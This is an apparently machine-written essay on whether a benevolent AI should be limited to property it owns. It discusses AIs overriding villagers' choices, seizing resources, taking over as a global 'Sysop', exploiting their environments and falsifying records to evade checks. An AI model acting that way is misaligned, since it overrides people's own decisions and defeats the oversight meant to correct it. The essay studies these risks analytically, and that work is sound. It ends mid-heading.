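# Whether a Benevolent AI's Influence Should Be Limited to Property It Owns

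## The question and the ideas it rests on

A powerful, benevolent AI could try to improve everything within its reach. Its makers could instead give it a property limit, a rule that confines its pursuit of good outcomes to what it owns or legitimately controls. The rule draws on long-standing ideas about owners, neighbours and trespassers from law and political philosophy, and applies them to an agent that may be far more capable than any human owner.

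Suppose a benevolent AI owns a data centre, an investment fund and a farm. The farm lies on a river, and a village lies downstream. The AI can see that the villagers waste money on bad loans, smoke, and lose topsoil every spring because they plough straight down the slope. Assume that the AI is right about all this.

An unrestricted benevolent AI would treat improving the village as part of its job. It would compare ways of getting the villagers out of debt, off tobacco and onto better farming, and choose the combination it expected to do the most good. It might give polite advice, but it might also alter the village shop's orders so that the cigarettes never arrive, or reprogram the tractors overnight to plough along the contour. It would judge these options only by their expected results, including how much the villagers would mind.

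A property-limited AI would run its own farm, fund and data centre as well as it could, and leave the villagers to make their own decisions about their fields, savings and health. Under most versions of the limit, it could still sell them better seed or publish what it knows about ploughing. The drawback is that if they ignored its advice, they would keep smoking and their soil would keep washing into the river.

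The simplest version of the proposal came from a reader, who claimed no expertise, commenting on an online discussion of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's views on value alignment (the problem of giving an AI objectives that match human values). The reader asked what would be wrong with giving the AI a rule such as "don't do things to people or their property without their permission". The reader granted that some people would think this a poor use of AI, but argued that it would respect everyone who disagreed with them. Other commenters raised several objections, including that every action affects somebody. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "do things to", "property" and "permission" mean.

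### The terms

An optimiser is a system that looks through the actions open to it, predicts how each would turn out according to some score, and takes one that scores high. To say that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for this: the score rises when the thing happens. Real systems have no time to check every action, so they take the best they find. The ideal version would pick

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}[\,U(w) \mid a\,]$$

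where $A$ is the set of available actions, $w$ is the state of the world that follows, $U$ is the score of that state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. For a benevolent optimiser, $U$ goes up when lives go better.

Global optimisation means steering everything within reach towards one such score, whoever it belongs to. (Mathematicians use the phrase for finding the best point anywhere in a search space, which is a different matter. An AI could search every possible planting plan and still touch only its own field.)

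Property is a bundle of rights over a thing, chiefly the rights to use it, exclude others from it and transfer it. The computer scientist Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, defines an agent as owning an object if it has authority over the object and the right to sell, damage or destroy it. By this definition, a hired manager on the AI's farm has authority over the tractors but does not own them, because he may not sell one and keep the money.

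The manager has legitimate control, meaning that the owner of a thing has given someone else authority over it within stated limits, such as a sum of money, a purpose or a period. Rosenbloom deliberately leaves open how an agent becomes an authority and what would make that authority legitimate. This gap is serious for a powerful AI, because a fund that grew through honest trading and one that grew through fraud can look identical on a balance sheet.

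Consent is agreement by the person with the right to give it, who knows roughly what they are agreeing to and could have refused. A village council cannot consent for a woman who owns a field unless she or the law has given it that power.

A spillover, which economists call an externality, is an effect that using one's own property has on somebody else. Fertiliser that washes from the AI's farm into the village wells is a spillover. Pollination of the village orchards by the AI's bees is also a spillover, so a rule against all spillovers would forbid some that the villagers welcome.

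A side constraint is a rule that the AI may not break even when breaking it would produce more good. A drafter could write a property limit as a side constraint, or could instead subtract a penalty from $U$ for each trespass. With a penalty, a large enough benefit to the village would outweigh the trespass.

### Three readings of the limit

"Keep the AI to its own property" could mean at least three rules. Each permits different acts and changes a different part of the calculation above. To see how, we can split the world $w$ into $h$, everything the AI owns or legitimately controls, and $v$, everything else, including the village.

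A limit on goals changes the score from $U(w)$ to $U(h)$, so the AI cares only about its own property and, presumably, the people who live or work on it. The village doesn't count toward this score, so leaving the smokers alone doesn't lower it.

This version protects the village rather poorly on its own, though it may sound like the safest. Harm to the village doesn't affect the AI's score either, so the AI could dam the river to irrigate its fields and give no weight to the villagers' dry wells. An AI with a narrow goal may also want a lot of resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it can always gain a little more by becoming surer that there really are ten, so it never has a reason to stop. Similarly, an AI that cared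 only about keeping its farm from flooding could want the village's land for embankments to make flooding even less likely, though it had no wish to improve the villagers.

A limit on means leaves the AI's goal unchanged and shortens the list of actions $A$. The AI can still care about the villagers, but it may act only with what it owns or what an owner has put under its control. This rules out tampering with the shop's orders or the tractors, but it still allows the AI to spend money. The fund could buy the village's debts from the bank and then refuse to renew the loan of any household that smokes. The AI would then have considerable influence over how the village lives, even though it had used only its own property at every step.

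A limit on effects restricts what happens to $v$, so the AI may not alter other people's property without consent. This forbids the dam if it dries out the village's fields, even though the AI built it on its own land with its own concrete. The debt purchase is harder to judge. The bank agreed to sell, and the sale does not immediately change any house, field or savings account. If the loan contracts allow the lender to sell the debt, the borrowers arguably consented when they signed. But they probably did not expect to owe money to a creditor that has views on tobacco. So the purchase may be allowed, depending on what counts as altering a person's property and how much the borrowers' original consent covers.

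The limit on means forbids some actions that the limit on effects allows, so the limit on effects isn't simply the stricter rule. Suppose the AI copies patient records from the village clinic to find out who smokes. Copying leaves the records unchanged, so a ban on altering property, read literally, doesn't cover it. A limit on means does, because the clinic's computer is not the AI's to use.

| Act | Limit on goals | Limit on means | Limit on effects |
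|---|---|---|---|
| Reprogram the villagers' tractors for their benefit | No motive | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Buy the village's debt to change how people live | No motive | Allowed | Unclear |
| Dam the river on the AI's own land, drying out the village's fields | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden without consent |
| Copy the clinic's records and alter nothing | Allowed, if it helps the farm | Forbidden | Allowed, read literally |
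| Manage a villager's field at her request | No motive, unless she pays | Allowed | Allowed |

The reader's rule about permission limits the AI's effects on people as well as on their property. It is worded as a side constraint, so the AI may care about the village but must ask first. A drafter can also limit both means and effects, which would stop the dam and the copying but leave the debt purchase in doubt.

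### What existing AI systems can call their own

The AI in the example holds title to a farm. Under current law, the deed would almost certainly have to be in someone else's name. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), a paper on the legal ties people might form with AI systems, notes that current law generally treats these systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own, hold or transfer assets.

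Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin list owning property among the things an AI cannot do. Tennessee's ban dates from April 2026. FastDemocracy's *Tennessee HB 849* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, says that "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, a software program or any type of machine. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The AI Frontiers commentary opposes the bans as premature and expects them to have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no such rights to lose. The bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

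Two proposed laws would bring AI systems closer to owning property. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a Delaware proposal for a company, with a single human or corporate member, that could hold and sell property at an AI agent's direction. The company would own a farm, for example, and the AI would run it. The proposal was still a draft and had not reached the legislature when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) covered it on 19 November. Argentina's plan for "non-human corporations" would require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was still a bill in late September, when *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026) reported experts' objections to it.

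So for existing systems, "its own" has to mean what somebody has delegated to them. For example, the founders of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, signed the lease and then handed the running of the shop to an AI agent called Luna, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose and hired the staff, but the company of the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs, formally employs them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The bounds are fairly easy to state because Luna was given a specific sum, a specific shop and a specific purpose. Luna has also made some large and unnecessary orders, according to KTVU. Those were bad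 uses of the shop's money, but a property limit would not rule them out as long as Luna spent only what the founders had given it.

In one respect, an AI has less freedom with delegated property than with property it owns. It must stay within the property it was given and also use it for the owner's purpose. The AI in the example could give its farm to the villagers because it owns the farm. Luna controls the $100,000, but it would wrong the founders if it gave the money to a homeless shelter, because they provided it to run a shop.

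It is not always clear where the limit falls. An AI agent that operates someone's online account draws its authority from the account holder, as *Delegation Rights* (2026) explains. But it is legally unsettled whether account holders may choose an automated agent to exercise rights they already have. If a villager gave the AI her bank login and asked it to sort out her loans, she would have consented, but the bank might still object. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own can quickly disappear in practice. This could happen if an AI ran a family's fund for decades and nobody checked the accounts.

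Current law handles most of this by looking for the human or company behind the agent. According to a report that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses, when an AI agent does harm, the law traces the harm to a principal, who bears obligations and whom the injured party can pursue. The paper itself proposes a registry that would refuse any agent without a clear owner. If a registered agent lost its principal, it would be cut off when its credentials expired.

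Delegation does not settle what an AI may use if it has no principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and could run indefinitely, with no owner or none that anyone can identify. Such an AI could not set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it, although *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) allows that it might in theory create a limited liability company without members. Until the law lets it own something, it has no property and no owner to delegate any. Read literally, a property limit would bar it from using anything, including the servers it runs on.

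## Whether to limit a benevolent AI at all

Under a property limit, a villager who ignores the AI's good advice about tobacco may die of a lung cancer that the AI could have prevented. Anyone who drafts the limit accepts such deaths and should be able to explain how the limit benefits the village. Part of the explanation concerns who is entitled to decide, and would hold even if the AI were right about everything. The rest depends on the chance that the AI is wrong.

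### Good goals and other people's atoms

Writers on AI risk often use the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone, without malice, because it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), points out that a utilitarian with enough power would also have reason to turn people's atoms into something it values more.

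A total utilitarian wants the world to contain as much well-being as possible. Suppose that well-being is pleasure. Some arrangement of matter, called hedonium, yields the most pleasure per atom, and living people are very unlikely to be that arrangement. So an AI with this goal and no other would take the villagers apart and build hedonium. Replacing pleasure with beauty or fun doesn't help, because living people are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce those either.

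Most people who want a benevolent AI don't have this in mind. They would add that the AI should care about what the villagers want, and the villagers want to stay alive. Carlsmith calls this niceness, meaning giving others' preferences some weight of their own. He doesn't think an agent should care only about preferences. An AI that did would have to satisfy those of sadists too, and work out what it owes to people who don't exist yet.

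Giving weight to the villagers' wish to live may not be enough to save them, though. If that wish counts for a million units and the hedonium for a billion, the hedonium still outweighs it. This is again the difference between a penalty and a side constraint. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more powerful, because it can produce more good to weigh against their wish.

Carlsmith thinks that saying such an AI simply has the wrong values conflates two worries. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain power, by whatever route, and use it to shape a future with little of value in it. Human societies have old and strong rules against killing and stealing, but it is much less clear that they have any rule against wanting strange things.

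To separate the worries, he imagines a human sect whose members love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend their own money on paperclips, which they keep in their own garages and warehouses. Their values are very different from everyone else's, but by ordinary liberal standards nobody has a complaint against them, any more than against a neighbour who collects stamps.

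A utilitarian does have a complaint, because the warehouses could hold something better and the stamp collector could spend those evenings on something better. Carlsmith calls this a meddling preference, which is a preference about what someone else does inside their own sphere. Roughly, a person's sphere is the part of the world that properly belongs to them. Literal property is the clearest case, and control of one's own body is another. The AI's wish that a villager would give up smoking is mostly a meddling preference (less so if her children breathe the smoke). Its wish that nobody would steal her tractor isn't one, because it is about keeping people's spheres intact.

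Good intentions don't produce respect for boundaries, because a benevolent optimiser's score $U(w)$ ranks whole worlds from better to worse, and those worlds include other people's property. Philosophers call such a ranking an axiology. If the score rises when people are healthier, it rises when a villager stops smoking, no matter who brought that about or how. A score could instead rank worlds only by how well people respected each other's boundaries, but Carlsmith finds that people rarely hold such a view in practice.

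Carlsmith tests the point on a case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine that slow-moving aliens had trapped him in a computer and that their society had something like factory farming, and asked whether he should take over their world. Carlsmith notices that the case for taking over depends on the suffering. If the aliens were peaceful, suffered nothing and used all their resources to make paperclips, he thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, even though he likes fun far more than paperclips. Carlsmith accepts that preventing abuse can justify crossing a boundary, including when someone abuses children or digital minds on their own property.

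Carlsmith then considers a harder case for his view, in which the paperclip lovers are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else and come to own most of what there is through honest trade. Everyone else keeps a large and secure garden, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he insists that it is a different kind of bad thing from an invasion and doesn't justify the same response. He also concedes at the end of the essay that a world could respect property and obey its laws while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from it, so somebody with enough power has to care about those things.

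This is a good argument for anyone who already accepts the liberal view of boundaries, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the view takes a side. A convinced utilitarian could answer that lungs matter more than garden fences. The concession also matters to a drafter, because a property limit stops the AI from taking the village but doesn't make the village or the farm a good place, and at most leaves room for people who want to do so.

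### What happens if the goal is slightly wrong

A drafter with no special liking for liberalism may still want a limit, because the AI's idea of the good could be mistaken. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that roughly tracks what we want tends to stop tracking it once we aim at the measure. Carlsmith's companion essay *An even deeper atheism* describes extremal Goodhart, the version that matters most for a powerful AI. Over a small range of options, a slightly wrong score usually matches the true one. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, and the options that do best on the wrong score may be no better than random on the true one.

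For example, household income is a fair guide to how well the villagers live if the choice is between ploughing methods, but among all possible ways of running a village, the one with the highest income might involve sixteen-hour days and no school.

Yudkowsky's own examples are more drastic. If an otherwise perfect account of human values left out the dislike of boredom, the best future by that account might be a single excellent experience repeated over and over. If it left out consciousness, the best future might be a flourishing civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

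In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so having more of one eventually means having less of another. The robot keeps improving the attributes in its goal, and if it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could take resources from a missing attribute, use them to improve one in its goal, and score higher.

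Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer wants advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and values the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The system's goal mentions only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is so hard to measure. With a starting point chosen for illustration and a floor of zero, the numbers could run like this:

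| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer's total rises and then falls below where it began, while the system's score rises throughout. Someone who checked halfway would conclude that the system was working very well.

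The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like. The missing attributes must be able to fall far enough, and no attribute may be able to grow without limit while the person's total utility stays above some fixed level. (Formally, the set of feasible states at or above any given utility must be closed and bounded.) These conditions are plausible for many things people care about, but they need not always hold. The theorem also concerns a robot that pursues a fixed goal to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the person can do better by revising the goal at intervals, or by giving the robot a goal that takes account of the whole state of the world, an approach they connect with proposals to make AIs avoid large impacts.

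An AI that works only on its farm can run down whatever its goal omits there, but not in the rest of the village, as long as the limit holds. That protection may not be a decisive reason for the limit, because the limit also gives up expected gains elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 villages, and the AI's goal is right with probability 0.9. Each village that it optimises gains 1 if the goal is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. The average gain is then 0.4 for one village and 40 for all 100, so if the gamble is worth taking in one village, it looks a hundred times as good in all of them.

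What changes the answer is the chance to look before going on. If the AI works in one village first, and the others copy it only if things go well, the expected gain is

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 5 = 89.5$$

which is more than twice as much. The undamaged villages can see the mistake, refuse to repeat it and help to repair it. So the argument from error supports starting small and spreading by invitation. It doesn't show that the AI should stay small for ever. It also assumes that the mistake is visible in the first village, and some mistakes appear only at a larger scale or after a longer time.

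The calculation also doesn't help much if the limit confines many copies of one AI. If a thousand farms had separate owners and carefully limited AIs, but all the AIs shared one slightly wrong goal, the same error would appear on every farm. People are protected here by others doing something different, and a property limit guarantees that only if those others keep some of the property.

People still dispute how fragile human values are. Carlsmith says that the extremal Goodhart argument isn't airtight, and that it needs an account of when and why the two scores diverge. The economist Robin Hanson was still contesting the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated it in a book. One of Hanson's older replies is that future humans will probably have different values from ours too. Carlsmith takes this further. If tiny differences in values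 are fatal under extreme optimisation, then most people's values are fatal to most other people, and a drafter can't make global optimisation safe by giving the AI the drafter's own values. This seems a reason to doubt either extreme fragility or extreme optimisation. The more modest claim, that a large error does more damage when it reaches further, holds either way.

A local goal doesn't keep the AI's actions local, however. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems exploited their surroundings. Some used bugs in a simulated physics engine to "surf" on boxes, and others exploited physical effects in the laboratory or the people there to help. It concludes that optimisation pressure isn't confined to the nominal boundaries of a task. So an AI that cares only about its farm may still use the village's water. *Godseed* (2014), which proposes confining dangerous AIs to a precisely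 marked region of space and time, adds a non-interference clause because changes inside the region could affect the rest of the universe. The argument from error therefore supports limiting an AI's means or effects, but gives rather little support to limiting only its goals.

### A world in two halves

In *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, Alex Turner imagines a universe split in two by a boundary that can't fail. You live in one half, and an AI operates in the other, which contains no people. You give the AI its goal at the start, and after that nothing passes between the halves, not even information.

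Write $h$ for the AI's half and $v$ for yours, as with the farm and the village. Turner assumes that utility is the sum of what the two halves contribute, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[U_h(h) \mid a] + \mathbb{E}[U_v(v)].$$

The action $a$ appears only in the first term, so the second term stays the same whatever the AI does and can't affect which action scores highest. Even if the AI strongly disliked how you live, it would gain nothing by planning against you. Likewise, its choices don't change the term for your half in your own utility. Turner concludes that the danger of AIs seeking power over people depends on the structure of the world as well as the AI's goal.

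In Turner's example, the AI's goal can cover both halves. You are safe because physics limits the AI's effects. A property limit is meant to get the same result through a rule, but in our world physics doesn't enforce it.

The farm and the village share a river, a market and the air, which contradicts the most obvious assumption, that the two halves don't interact. Once $a$ appears in both terms, the AI can raise its score by changing the village, and the village's land and water become useful for changing the farm.

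It also matters that the AI's score is a sum of separate terms for its farm and the village. If the AI wanted its farm to be the most productive on the river, a bad harvest in the village would raise its score, and the score couldn't be split into separate terms. People's values often can't be split this way either. For example, an orchard may matter more after someone fells the only other one of its kind.

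Turner also assumes that the AI considers only what its actions cause. He notes that under some other decision theories, it might commit to making human utility as low as it could unless your half turned out as well as possible by the AI's own standard. It would have to do this damage in its own half, which you also care about. He also admits that an AI with enough computing power could simulate people in its half and harm them.

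Several commenters thought the example hid the difficulty. One pointed out that even a solitary agent has reasons to preserve itself, improve its technology and gather resources. The boundary separates the AI from potential victims but leaves those reasons in place, so if the boundary failed after a century, the AI that got out would have spent that century growing stronger. Another commenter argued that the stakes are low only if you don't care about the other half, and that you can lower the stakes of any problem by not caring how it turns out. Turner answered that an AI that can't kill you is less dangerous than one that can. That is surely right, though Turner is conceding that a badly run half of the universe is a loss.

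A third complaint, and the most useful to a drafter, is that if nothing can cross the boundary, nobody can see what the AI is doing or correct it, which rules out every method of alignment that relies on feedback. A real property line can avoid this problem, unlike Turner's, because it can restrict the AI without restricting inspectors. But it won't show whether the AI is safe to let out. When someone suggested testing an AI on the Moon or Pluto first, another commenter asked why good behaviour in an empty place would predict good behaviour on Earth. The same doubt applies to the first of the hundred villages if it differs much from the other ninety-nine.

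### The case for a single set of rules

So far the alternative to a limit has been an AI that reprograms tractors. Its best defenders had something much less intrusive in mind.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, considers a future divided among many AIs, each running its own domain with perfect defences, and raises two objections. First, the owner of one domain might create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Second, the arrangement might not last, because each new superintelligence could be an aggressor, and sooner or later one of them will be. If each had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of having none would be about 37% among 100 superintelligences and less than 1% among 500.

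He therefore thought it likely that a benevolent AI would become a "Sysop", a single operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Someone who disliked interference could use his own matter as he pleased, and would notice the Sysop only if he tried something like building a laser to fire at someone else's house, which would fail. Yudkowsky also sketched a property system in which each of the six billion people then alive would get an equal share of the solar system, and anyone who created a new person would have to give that person enough to live on.

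The Sysop would enforce property boundaries everywhere while being subject to none itself. This seriously challenges a property limit, because a world of limited AIs still needs someone to stop the laser. But the argument only supports global policing, and doesn't require the AI to improve anybody's lungs. The police also needn't be the same agent as the benevolent farmer, or have unlimited power. Yudkowsky gave the whole job to one AI partly because he thought that power corrupts humans for evolutionary reasons that wouldn't apply to a well-designed mind. A drafter who doubts this will worry about the Sysop's permanent power to interfere, even if the Sysop never uses it.

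*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) shifted the choice of rules from the AI to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky expected a good outcome to involve a small set of universal background rules, more like laws of nature than laws of a state, that would leave the details of individual lives alone. His example of an existing rule that people might prefer to replace is that they age, weaken and die.

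By December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Eliezer Yudkowsky envisioned a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. He described himself as strongly individualistic, and his most painful memories were of people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better.

*Free to Optimize*, which Yudkowsky published a month later, explains why the rules should be few and stable. Judges follow precedent even when they could improve on it, because people need to know what the law will be in order to plan. An AI's help could also undermine people's plans. Suppose an AI ensures that you have at least \$1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn \$999,750 and gives you \$250. If you had stayed in bed, it would have given you the full million, so your work made no difference to the result. If the AI instead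 gave everyone \$1,000,000 and left, it would help you more but control you less, because the \$999,750 you earned would be added to its gift.

This example is a problem for both sides. The property limit was supposed to keep people in charge of their lives, and the example shows that a powerful AI could improve the whole world and still leave them in charge. It also shows that the limit might not protect that control. If the AI gave you the \$250 from its own fund and you gladly accepted, it would have touched nothing of yours, but you would still have lost control of how your year turned out.

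Yudkowsky liked the background rules but refused to write them into the AI. He said they were guesses, and that removing them once they were built in would be harder than adding them later. He also harshly criticized people who proposed ten commandments for AI, because an AI that followed ten principles would harm whatever they left out. This criticism applies to a property limit if the limit is the AI's whole goal. It is weaker against a limit on means, which lists what the AI may use and puts everything else off limits. If the drafter forgets to list the village church, for example, the AI has to leave the church alone.

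Someone would still have to install the better rules, and the defence is weakest on this point. Hanson replied to *What I Think, If Not Why* that many people wouldn't be grateful for this. They would see building an AI meant to rule the world as an act of war, however many people's wishes it considered. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie fairly isn't on the same moral level as someone who seizes it. That is true, but people may also ask who gave him the authority to divide it. In Yudkowsky's 2004 scheme, as he first described it, a strong preference held by a tenth of humanity could outweigh a weak one held by most of it, but a single villager had no veto, whereas a property limit would give her one over her own field.

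A commenter on *Free to Optimize* also objected that rules that made life better might have to be so complicated that only an intelligent agent could apply them. The rule "no one starves" is short, but something has to decide what counts as starving and where the food comes from. The villagers would then be living under an agent's judgement, which they couldn't predict the way they predict gravity.

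### Whether the AI would discover property for itself

Peter McCluskey (2007) makes a shorter objection in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*. He was criticising Tim Freeman's proposal, which was designed to ensure that a superhuman AI would pay for goods such as groceries. McCluskey, whose blog describes him as a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator, asked why anyone needed to build this requirement in, though he did not object to the AI paying.

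If a benevolent AI can infer what people value from how they behave, and can model how property rights affect them, then limiting it to property it owns is either unnecessary or harmful. If property rights will still serve people well in a world with powerful AI, the AI should work that out and respect them without being limited. If they won't, the AI will have found something better, and it is hard to see why we should insist on the worse arrangement.

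The natural reply is that we couldn't tell whether the AI had found something better or had made a mistake. McCluskey raises this himself, and says that if we have no decent way to check an AI's effect on things like happiness, we don't seem to understand what we mean by maximising utility. He intends this as a reason to work on that understanding instead of adding special rules, but it weakens his own argument more. An AI can't reliably maximise something that its makers can't define, and inferring it from behaviour could leave an attribute out. His conclusion holds only if, as he says, our other methods of checking the AI show no flaws, which is a lot to assume.

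Yudkowsky, who wanted the global version, also held that testing can't guarantee that an AI has the right values. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that nobody can prove an agent will produce only good outcomes, because the proof would need a complete and correct model of the world, and that even moderate confidence requires strong restrictions on what the agent can do and where it operates. A property limit is roughly that sort of restriction. It's also easier to check whether an AI has obeyed such a limit than whether its actions will do good. A camera can record whether the AI's tractor went into the villagers' field last night, but it's very hard to predict whether the villagers will be better off in thirty years.

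The easier question can still be hard to answer, because an AI that could fool us about happiness might also be able to alter the camera footage or the land register. The 2016 paper warns that no clear line separates restrictions that guarantee good outcomes from those with loopholes, and that restrictions may also rule out good behaviour. So the verification reply justifies a limit as the better bet, but it doesn't show that the limit is safe.

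Another reason not to let the AI replace property rights on its own authority is that people's refusals can reveal its mistakes. When a villager turns down the AI's seed, she may be making a mistake, or she may know something about her soil that the AI's model lacks. If the AI abolished her right to refuse because it had calculated that refusals did more harm than good, it would lose a good way of finding out that its calculation was wrong.

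McCluskey's question gets stronger as the AI's record gets longer. After forty years of advice that always turned out to be right, "we can't verify it" would start to sound like an excuse. But by then the villagers could verify it as well as anyone, and could hand over as much control as they liked. The limit only prevents the AI from introducing a better system without them; they could still choose to adopt one. The limit's main drawback is in improvements that need everyone's agreement, such as draining a malarial marsh with forty owners, where one refusal can leave the whole village at risk.

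### One goal that asks for different things in different places

It would be a mistake to defend the limit by saying that a global optimiser must make everywhere the same. A single goal can ask for different things in different places. If $v_i$ is the part of the world that belongs to person $i$, and $u_i$ measures how well it matches what that person wants there, the AI could maximise

$$U(w) = \sum_i u_i(v_i).$$

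This AI acts everywhere, but it gives the stamp collector stamps and the noise musician noise. Each person's values count most within that person's own boundaries, much as they do now with homes or countries. This weighting avoids the hedonium problem, which came from a score that was highest when one substance was everywhere.

Such an AI would be far better to live under than the paperclip maximiser, and the complaint about uniformity would not apply to it. The argument from error would still apply in part, because the AI has to work out every $u_i$, and a systematic mistake in its method would affect every garden in the world at once. For instance, if it tended to confuse what people want with what they do when tired, it would give everyone more of what they do when tired.

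Here the boundaries are part of the score, either because the designers included them or because the AI concluded that people are happier with them. The smoker keeps her cigarettes only as long as the AI judges that her $u_i$ favours them. If the AI decided that she really wanted to have quit, the sum would rise when her cigarettes didn't arrive. Under a property limit, the AI could hold the same opinion but would still have to ask her.

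## Deciding what the AI owns and how it may gain more

A villager's right to refuse covers only what belongs to her. Once the AI has bought her field, it can plough along the contour without asking anyone. So a property limit gives a benevolent AI a reason to acquire things, because each purchase gives it more that it may use as it thinks best. Whoever drafts the limit has to decide both what the AI owns at the start and how it may gain more.

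### Delegated authority, a company or full title

The most cautious choice is for the AI to own nothing and act only within authority that someone delegates to it. The registry in *Law at the Speed of AI* works this way, although its design could accommodate AI persons if the law ever recognised them. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* suggests that a bounded expense allowance and the continuation of existing contracts may be the most that current law can reasonably offer. Its reason is that AIs that accumulated wealth and spent it independently would be a new kind of economic actor, whose interests might not match ours.

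Under delegation, a benevolent AI can do only as much good as its principal wants done. If a family put it in charge of their farm, it could terrace the slopes and raise the yield, but it couldn't send grain to a hungry village unless the family agreed.

A company would give the AI more freedom to act. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The AI manager would hold a secure digital key and could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to \$100. Anything an AI did with the company's credentials would count as the company's act, so the company couldn't escape blame by claiming that a subordinate AI had exceeded its orders. The owners' names would be on record, and they could normally lose no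 more than the value of their stake.

An A-corp could hold the deed to the farm, and the AI could lease land, borrow and hire. The human owners could still take all the assets as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues add that owners of a successful A-corp might rationally pay the AI a "salary", meaning permission to use some of the assets for its own goals. A benevolent AI could spend its salary on the village clinic, but its size would depend on how much the owners valued the AI's work.

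Under full ownership, the AI has no human owner. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast episode on AI property rights, Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize argues that some AIs should be free to earn wages, refuse tasks, make contracts and hold stocks, bonds and land. He means AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across situations, and doesn't think the idea makes sense for a system like Claude 4.5 Opus. Humans could still own land and companies and live off the returns. Part of his case is that AIs with property would have a reason to keep everyone's property secure. A benevolent AI with these rights could found a hospital, or buy a forest and leave it alone.

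| | Delegated authority | A-corp | Full title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the deed to the farm? | The family | The company, which humans own | The AI |
| Who keeps the profit? | The family | The owners, less any AI "salary" | The AI |
| Can the AI give a field to the village? | Only if the family agrees | Its key gives it the power, but the owners may object | Yes |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The family | The owners | Only a court or legislature |

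Full title is the furthest from current law. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that the EU has withdrawn a proposal for "electronic personhood". An ownerless AI might in theory create a company without members, but the company would be temporary, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* finds it uncertain whether it could lawfully last beyond a 90-day grace period. There is still a practical argument for giving such an AI some legal standing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that a self-funding AI without an owner leaves a gap in accountability that personhood might fill. If the AI had its own assets, people it injured could at least sue to recover damages from them.

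*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) makes a more principled objection to delegation. It argues that an AI is no longer a straightforward object of ownership once it pursues goals that nobody can fully predict or control, changes its own objectives, reasons strategically about its position and responds to norms. This bears much more on whether people may own the AI than on whether the AI may own a farm. A monk under a vow of poverty owns nothing, even though nobody owns him. A drafter could likewise accept the whole argument and still give the AI no property, though the AI, unlike the monk, would not have chosen this limit.

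### Who controls an account that an AI operates

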